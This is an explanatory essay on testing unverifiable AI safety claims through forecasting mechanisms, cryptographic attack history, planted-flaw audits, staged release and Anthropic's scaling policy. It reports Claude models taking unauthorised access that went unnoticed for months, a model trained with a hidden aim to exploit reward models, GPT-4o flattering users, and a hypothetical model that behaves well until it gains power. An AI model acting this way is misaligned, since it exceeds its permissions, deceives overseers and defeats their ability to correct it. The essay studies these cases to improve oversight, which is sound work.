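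### Looking for a question that would settle the dispute

A market on a nearer event pays traders sooner, while they can still use the money. It helps with a later claim only if the early event should change people's minds about that claim, as with any surrogate endpoint. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues searched for such events. In 2023 they had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

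The participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each possible answer would change their view. The best question for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

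An average of 5% can include large changes of mind in some cases. To illustrate one of the more informative questions, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant who starts at 25%. The question has a 20% chance of an answer that would lower this estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a comparably informative question would move the estimate to 3.4% or 0.4%, so the two would still be far apart even if the sceptic's estimate more than tripled.

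The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Better questions may exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find them. They also suspect that when people disagree this much, no single early question is likely to bring them much closer, because if one existed, the disagreement would already be smaller.

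Some of the dispute concerns timing. The two groups' medians were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. No market or panel will last long enough to score those forecasts.

### Newer panels and AI forecasters

More recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to underestimate it, as those from 2022 did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These forecasts were about what AI can do, and someone who predicts that accurately can still be wrong about whether it is safe.

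The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In one round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked about smaller harms, including financial losses from cybercrime. The questions about smaller harms are more useful for scoring forecasters, because some of those harms will probably happen before the panel ends.

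The panel has also begun to repeat its questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first repeat, on how AI will have affected society by 2040. Repeating a question allows one check on the forecasters before the outcome is known. If they are using their information well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. If a panel raised its estimate of a risk in every round, its later estimates would imply that its first was too low.

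The institute asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as the best match. The panel's first report mistakenly presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. The two can differ, because a forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

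AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general models are about six months behind. This lowers the cost of research, which makes more mispricings worth correcting. Alexander treats the extent to which this success carries over to other kinds of questions as an open problem, beginning with conditional ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Safety claims are often conditional, for example when a developer says that a model will cause no serious harm if certain safeguards stay in place. It is also awkward to ask an AI model whether its successors will be safe, particularly if it might have a stake in the answer.

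### Paying forecasters without an outcome

If the outcome won't be known in time, an organiser can still score forecasters by comparing their answers. The simplest way is to pay two people when their answers match, but this rewards the obvious answer. A researcher who alone has noticed a subtle flaw in a model would expect the other person to say the model is fine, and would earn more by saying the same.

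In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser instead divides forecasters randomly into two groups and pays the members of each according to how close their group's median forecast is to the other group's. A group's median is usually more accurate than a single forecast, so a forecaster trying to predict the other group's median has some reason to work out the truth.

Lehmann describes a test by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for accuracy, and some earned more for matching the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Those paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group and only slightly less accurate than those paid for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters' own pay depended on real outcomes, so the test doesn't show what happens when both groups are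 only predicting each other. Forecasters may also leave out information that the other group is unlikely to have.

*Peer prediction* tries to make private information worth reporting. Suppose everyone agrees that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that an auditor gets a bad impression of 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. The organiser then does the following:

1. Ask each auditor for a verdict, "bad" or "fine".
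2. Convert it into a forecast of another auditor's verdict. By Bayes' rule, an auditor with a bad impression should expect a second auditor to have one too with a probability of 57%. After a good impression the figure is 14%.
3. Score that forecast against the second auditor's actual verdict, using the logarithmic rule.

If the other auditor is honest, an auditor with a bad impression of a model expects a higher score for reporting it (−0.68) than for hiding it (−1.19), even though most models are fine and "fine" is the more common verdict.

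The weakness is that both auditors can score higher by being dishonest. If both always say "fine", each scores −0.15 every time, compared with an average of −0.47 when both are honest. Lehmann reports an experiment in which players of a repeated peer-prediction game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Players who received a flat fee were more truthful. But the game made collusion easy and honesty took no effort, so a flat fee might do worse when forecasters must work to get their information.

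In a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict the distribution of everyone else's answers. In most studies presented as tests of the method, researchers told participants that honest answers would be rewarded most, but didn't explain the scoring. Participants did become more honest, but being told this might have had the same effect even if it were false.

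### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever they know themselves, and reports a probability once.
2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
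3. When it closes, the last forecast, r, becomes the reference.
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for how much they improved on the previous forecast, judged by the reference.

If a forecaster moves the market from p to q, the payment is

r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

This is the ordinary market payment averaged over the two outcomes, using r as the probability of the event. At $100 a point, a forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns $16.70 if the last forecast is 80% and loses $8.72 if it is 50%.

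The flat fee for the last k forecasters prevents earlier forecasters from raising their scores by misleading the last one. Srinivasan and colleagues imagine a forecaster whose private evidence will lead to a belief of either 49% or 99%, followed by a last forecaster who knows almost nothing. Before subtracting the previous forecast's score, someone who believes 49% would score −0.693 by saying so and −0.055 by claiming 99%, because the false claim would persuade the last forecaster to say about 99% too. When at least k people with information of their own come in between, their evidence outweighs the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with k large enough, each forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is.

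The payments still reward agreement with the last forecast rather than with the actual outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the last forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen everyone's reports and so knows more than anyone before. They concede that everyone could also settle on the same uninformative number. But forecasters who repeat the previous number don't improve on it, so everyone paid by the formula after the first would earn zero, while honest forecasters can expect to earn more. This improves on the peer-prediction example, in which the auditors earned most by always saying "fine".

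Experiments have not yet shown that people behave this way. In one that Lehmann describes, play-money markets that paid out at the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but the task was only to guess the share of black balls in an urn, and many participants failed a test on the rules. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business. Srinivasan and colleagues also call for tests.

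Forecasters who are good at predicting other people's views may not be more accurate about the events themselves. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting the others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. Rewarding agreement would have favoured those lower estimates before any outcome had shown that they were more accurate.

The proof also assumes that forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. This is doubtful for AI safety, where most outsiders read the same system card and test results. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring safety by 7 to 3, would raise someone's confidence in safety from 50% to 99.98%. If all ten came from a single test, they would justify only 70%. A forecaster who mistook the one test for ten would still be well paid if the last forecaster made the same mistake.

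## Does surviving years of attempts to break it make a claim credible?

Cryptographers also rely on claims that nobody can settle, but they ask for attacks instead of forecasts. To call a cipher secure is to say that no practical way of breaking it exists, and for almost every cipher in use nobody knows how to prove that. So designers publish the whole method, keep only the key secret, and invite other experts to break it. If skilled people try for years and fail, the field begins to trust the cipher. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. (She won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

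### SIKE

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore held an open competition for replacements, in which teams submitted designs and others tried to break them. The first conference was in April 2018, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a web page the agency keeps up to date. NIST (2024) announced the first three finished standards in August 2024.

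One of the candidates was SIKE, which used SIDH, a method dating from 2011. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) describes the previously known attacks as either far too slow or effective only against special versions or uses of SIDH. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key on an ordinary computer. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that a program running the attack on a single processor core took about an hour at the lowest security level and about 20 hours at the highest. The same program took under five minutes to solve a smaller challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

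The attack depended on a theorem from 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. The theorem was older than SIDH, but for eleven years nobody published the connection between the two. A second group, whose paper is *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, then found a similar attack independently, although one of its members had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project.

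The competition exposed the flaw before SIKE became a standard. But anyone who judged SIKE by how long it had gone unbroken would have been most confident in it just before it was broken.

### AI as the attacker

HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had been open to attempts to break it since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours of work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement, though its designers had known of the attack since June.

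The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break, even though the estimated work needed to break one of them fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. Cryptographers leave a wide margin for surprises, often by using longer keys. Nobody knows how to add a comparable margin to a claim that an AI model has no hidden aim.

In October 2026, an AI-generated algorithm from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis says that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, whose exponent is roughly n × log log n ÷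 √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and all of those results lost that support at once.

Lance Fortnow, the complexity theorist who wrote that post, had defended such assumptions ten years earlier in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought they indicated real hardness because nobody was likely to disprove them soon. One of his examples, a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has now been disproved too, but AI proved another, the Unique Games Conjecture, in the same month.

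The refutation also has had no direct practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input anywhere near that large. People who relied on the false hypothesis to judge what real computers can do have therefore not yet been misled.

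The next surprise concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the standards more efficient. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered with AI, that exploits this structure. For some problems on these structured lattices, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, much more slowly than an exponential.

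A panel of cryptographers judged in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of the lattice, but the two standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether that will make the standards easier to break. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which one scheme can be replaced quickly. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

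Older cryptography may be more vulnerable. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now used online. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Five days earlier, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) had judged the new lattice schemes easier targets than systems from the 1970s because researchers had studied them for less time. The companies have not named the affected systems, so it is unclear how far this ranking was wrong, but long public study had not revealed these weaknesses.

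### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack supports a claim only to the extent that the attacker would have succeeded if there had been a flaw. The concept of detection power therefore also applies to the people or models searching for flaws.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that ten teams attack it. If there is a flaw, each team has a 30% chance of finding it. If those chances are independent, all ten teams would miss a flaw less than 3% of the time, and finding none would lower the probability of a flaw to 0.7%.

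Now suppose that half of all flaws can be found only with an idea from a field that none of the teams knows. The same ten failed attempts then lower the probability of a flaw only to 11.4%. A thousand more failed attempts by similar teams would lower it only to 11.1%.

SIKE seems to have had a flaw of this kind. Schneier quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, as saying that AI makes such flaws easier to find because language models can draw on more specialties than any one person and connect ideas across them. Marlinspike expects fewer surprises in factoring, the problem behind the widely used RSA system, because people from many fields have known about it for so long. On this view, human experts' failed attempts to break a claim are still evidence for it, and they are the strongest evidence when the experts came from many fields.

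Failed attacks by AI systems should also be given limited weight. In October, OpenAI's system solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that this was under 10% of the problems it was given. If such a system had a 10% chance of finding a flaw in a cipher when one existed, its failure would lower a 20% probability of a flaw to about 18%.

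The result of an attempted attack also depends on how much effort goes into it. Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the model was reluctant at first. The researchers kept encouraging it, and it had refined a new attack after three days and a billion tokens (word fragments) of output. If they had given up on the first day, they would have recorded a failed attack.

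CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report what they tried to break, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and CIRG already treats that failure as meaningful evidence. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theory behind these lattices. The failure is stronger evidence because Anthropic had just succeeded against structured lattices, which shows that its methods can find flaws of this general kind.

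Outsiders can learn from the absence of published attacks only if a successful attacker would have published. If attackers have an 80% chance of finding a flaw but only a 25% chance of publishing it, the public has a 20% chance of learning about it. Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason to withhold their methods, which is to give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. But the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, according to Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites a 6 December Reuters report that the US National Security Agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. Goldwasser objects that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restrictions would also make a year without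 published attacks harder to interpret.

Public attempts to break a system are a better test of ciphers than of AI models. A cipher can stay the same for decades, and anyone can check a claimed break by seeing whether it recovers the key. AI developers replace their models every few months and often don't release the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Experts may also disagree about whether a strange answer reveals a hidden aim. Unlike a cipher, a model could also behave differently because someone is attacking it.

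### Planting flaws to test the searchers

An organiser can measure how well investigators detect flaws by planting one and seeing who finds it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) even where those scores were mistaken. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model and read its replies, did not.

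Most outside researchers have access like the fourth team's, so their failure to find a hidden aim in a commercial model may mean little. But three successes among only four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and one failure is not enough to tell whether the cause was poor access or bad luck. In the much larger *AuditBench* study, an AI investigator with the best tool succeeded in only 58% of runs.

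Establishing high detection power requires many planted flaws. If searchers find ten out of ten, the 95% lower bound on their detection power is 74%, because someone with a 74% chance of finding each flaw would find all ten about 5% of the time. To raise the bound to 95%, searchers must find 59 out of 59. The organiser should also include some models with no planted flaw, without telling the searchers which they are, to measure false alarms.

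Searchers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 6 natural ones. If they also found three-quarters of the natural flaws, the system had about 8, and about 2 remain.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

That estimate fails if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, and there are reasons to think they often are. Organisers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and planting them can leave traces. Marks and colleagues' model learned its aim partly from documents that described the reward models' supposed biases, and a team with the training data could search for those documents. An aim that arose by accident would probably not come from such documents. The best tool in *AuditBench* likewise had much of its success on models trained on such documents.

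Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers often train the model not to confess, while an accidental flaw may be obvious once someone looks. Auditors can partly check this by running their methods on old models with known natural flaws, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. But someone eventually noticed those flaws, so a good score on them is only weak evidence that the methods would find flaws nobody has noticed.

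Kalai's (2025) proposal in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* might supply flaws that nobody planted, though that is not its purpose. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests testing the process that produces a model instead of one finished model. Developers would run the whole process in many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and a program that checks whether the result was a failure. Unlike a real trial, a simulation can continue until disaster. By the rule of three, if 100 worlds produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 3%.

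That bound applies only to worlds drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and the real world may be unlike all of them. The method would also be expensive. But if the process failed in any simulated world, auditors would get a model whose flaw arose from ordinary training.

### Bounties and red teams

Developers can invite attacks by offering a bounty for flaws or recruiting a red team. A bounty can attract people with ideas that the developer's own experts lack. But nobody knows how many people tried, or how hard. If a search costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 prize, the searcher expects to win $5,000 and has no financial reason to start. A person who does find a flaw may also earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it. For these reasons, Microsoft's unclaimed prize for the SIKE challenge was weak evidence that SIKE was secure.

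With a red team, the developer knows how long people searched and what access they had. The developer can also give the team the model's weights and training data, which seem to matter when searching for hidden aims. But the developer usually chooses the team and decides when it stops, and may control what the team publishes. Members of a small team are also more likely than a crowd to share a blind spot.

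Bounties work best for claims that one clear example can refute, such as a claim that users cannot get a model to give a particular forbidden answer. Even for these claims, failed attacks on one version of the model are weaker evidence about the next version once the developer changes it. A red team with full access is probably better for testing whether a model has hidden aims.

Planted flaws would make both kinds of search easier to interpret. An organiser could offer ten models with planted flaws alongside the real one and pay the same prize for a flaw in any of them. If people found the flaws in eight of the ten within a month and nobody found one in the real model, the organiser would at least know that capable people had been looking.

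## When does releasing a system in stages give real evidence?

Auditors and bounty hunters look for flaws on purpose, but many flaws turn up only in ordinary use. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and reviews the results so far each time before giving more people access. A flaw that shows up early harms a small group, and the developer can fix it before anyone else is exposed.

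### How much a stage can reveal

If a failure occurs in a share p of uses, the probability of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 uses and a 63% chance in 100,000. In a million uses it is almost certain to appear.

Suppose a service handles 100 million uses a day, and its developer needs a day to notice this failure and withdraw the model. Releasing the model to everyone at once would cause about 1,000 failures, while a trial of a million uses would cause about ten. But if the developer's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the trial has a 63% chance of revealing the problem.

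After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n (the rule of three), so a next stage ten times as large could contain about 30 failures. That many may be acceptable if a failure is a rude reply. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, small stages don't make the release safe, because the first sign of trouble may be the catastrophe. Stages help with grave harms only when milder versions of the same problem tend to come first.

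### What drug trials can and cannot detect

Drug testing is the best-known example of staged release. In Phase 1, researchers usually give a new drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find safe doses and check for severe reactions. In Phase 2, they give it to as many as a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in perhaps 300 to 3,000 patients. Regulators sometimes approve a drug earlier through accelerated approval. After approval, doctors report side effects among the much larger number of people who take it.

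A drug side effect that affects one person in ten will almost certainly appear among 100 volunteers, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Among 3,000 people taking the drug, the one-in-1,000 effect has a 95% chance of appearing and a one-in-10,000 effect has a 26% chance. Effects that rare are often discovered only after the drug is approved.

A drug's harm is harder to detect when it makes a common illness more common. Suppose 2% of patients would have a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises this to 3%. In a trial with 1,500 patients in each group, researchers should expect 30 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 45 in the group taking it. They would find a statistically significant difference only about 42% of the time. Without a comparison group, they would probably not notice the increase, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks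 like any other.

Some harms also take longer to develop than a trial lasts. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a longer trial showed, in 2004, that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The increase appeared after about 18 months of use.

An AI developer faces the same difficulty in measuring a chatbot's effect on loneliness or delusions. The developer would have to keep a random group of users on the old model long enough for any effect to appear.

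### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

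Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost exactly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That still doesn't settle the question of deaths. Average drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries.

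Claims about less severe crashes can be checked much sooner, because human drivers have so many more of them.

| Miles driven | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a serious injury or death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million | 27 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 56.7 million | 214 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 271.3 million | 1,024 | 58 | 3 |

*What average human drivers would be expected to have over each distance, using Waymo's current benchmarks for injuries and the national rate for deaths. The distances are those covered by two earlier studies of Waymo and by its latest figures.*

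Researchers could have learned little about serious crashes from 7.14 million miles of driving, even if there had been none. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The estimates have also been stable. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and the figures are now 93% and 86%.

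Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders have examined some of the same records. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such records support a comparison only if the outcomes, the exposure and the driving conditions match. Waymo has tried to match them by using human benchmarks that leave out freeways, cover only the areas where its cars operate, and give more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on those streets. They provide little evidence about freeways,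 snowy cities or other companies' cars.

Each new city is also a new stage, and it starts with little evidence. Waymo has had no serious crashes in the Atlanta area, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Average drivers would typically have about two serious crashes over that distance, but about 15% of the time they would have none by luck.

### Capability thresholds as milestones

AI developers also divide development into stages. In a frontier safety policy, a company publishes *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which its models will need stronger safeguards. One example is being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

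Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, shows how this was meant to work. Anthropic could deploy, or even store, a new model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds for stronger ones. Otherwise, Anthropic first had to put the stronger safeguards in place and run further tests to confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones.

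A threshold works as a milestone, like a condition a funder attaches to the next instalment of a grant. It is useful only if the developer defines it in advance, can tell when a model has reached it, and must then act.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how these requirements have changed. The first version, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance, and Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

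In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls the company admitted at the time, which were mostly small. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

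In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

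The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, The Next Web reported. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

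The current text of Anthropic's new commitment goes a little further than matching competitors' safety efforts, which is all The Next Web describes it as doing. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it falls short of competitors that can all make such arguments. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

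GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That seems right, though it also means the earlier pledge gave outsiders less assurance than it appeared to. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

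Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic has kept some of its narrower promises. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It declared the goal met in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal had a date and a comparison, so outsiders could at least ask to see the results. Its next such promise is a framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development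 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### A threshold that Anthropic crossed by forecast

One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if AI capabilities are improving, or if it expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without AI's help, and automation is a plausible reason. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that it had been difficult to make precise.

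In August, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts what followed. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

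Zinner defends using forecasts because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmark scores show it. Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But a milestone is supposed to replace a forecast with an observation. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them, so its announcement is also a claim that they cannot yet check.

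Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop anything, since the policy requires a delay only in certain situations involving competitors. Anthropic's plans for that point include logging all critical development work, doing more ambitious security research and getting outside review of its risk reports.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. After the unauthorised access by Claude models, it paused some training while it added real-time monitoring and isolated its test environments more strongly, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria.

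On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) reports that it also put off the main training run for its next model until at least January, and Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) puts the delay at six weeks. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that it should slow down enough to proceed safely. Six weeks is long enough to install monitoring or search old transcripts, but too short to observe any harm that takes months to develop.

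### Four conditions

Waymo's miles are good evidence because four conditions hold:

1. Harm appears in proportion to use.
2. The company collects the necessary data from the start.
3. The company can reverse the release.
4. Someone must stop the release if the check fails.

The more Waymo's cars drive, the more crashes they have and record. Waymo can take its cars off the road, and regulators can also intervene. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise, three weeks after one of that company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

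A hosted chatbot can meet these conditions for ordinary misbehaviour. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, after users showed what the tests had missed. Deliberate misuse fits these conditions less well, because harm may not grow steadily with use. A model might go through millions of conversations without helping anyone build a weapon, until one person finds a way around its safeguards and shares the method with thousands of others.

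A staged release gives real evidence only if someone examines the data it produces. Anthropic did not discover Claude's unauthorised access of January 2026 until August, so any decision to widen the release in between would have relied on a record that wrongly appeared to show no such incident.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove what it has already produced. If it had written insecure software for a thousand companies, they would still be running that software after the developer switched the model off.

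The duty to stop is the condition developers can most easily neglect. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks competitors' models already pose. A drug company, by contrast, needs a regulator's permission to start selling a drug.

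### A model that waits for more power

Releasing a system in stages gives the least evidence about a model that behaves well until it has enough power to succeed at pursuing a different goal. Adding users gives the developer more observations of the model, but only while it has little power. If the model would misbehave only when it controlled important systems, a million of these conversations would be no more informative than a thousand.

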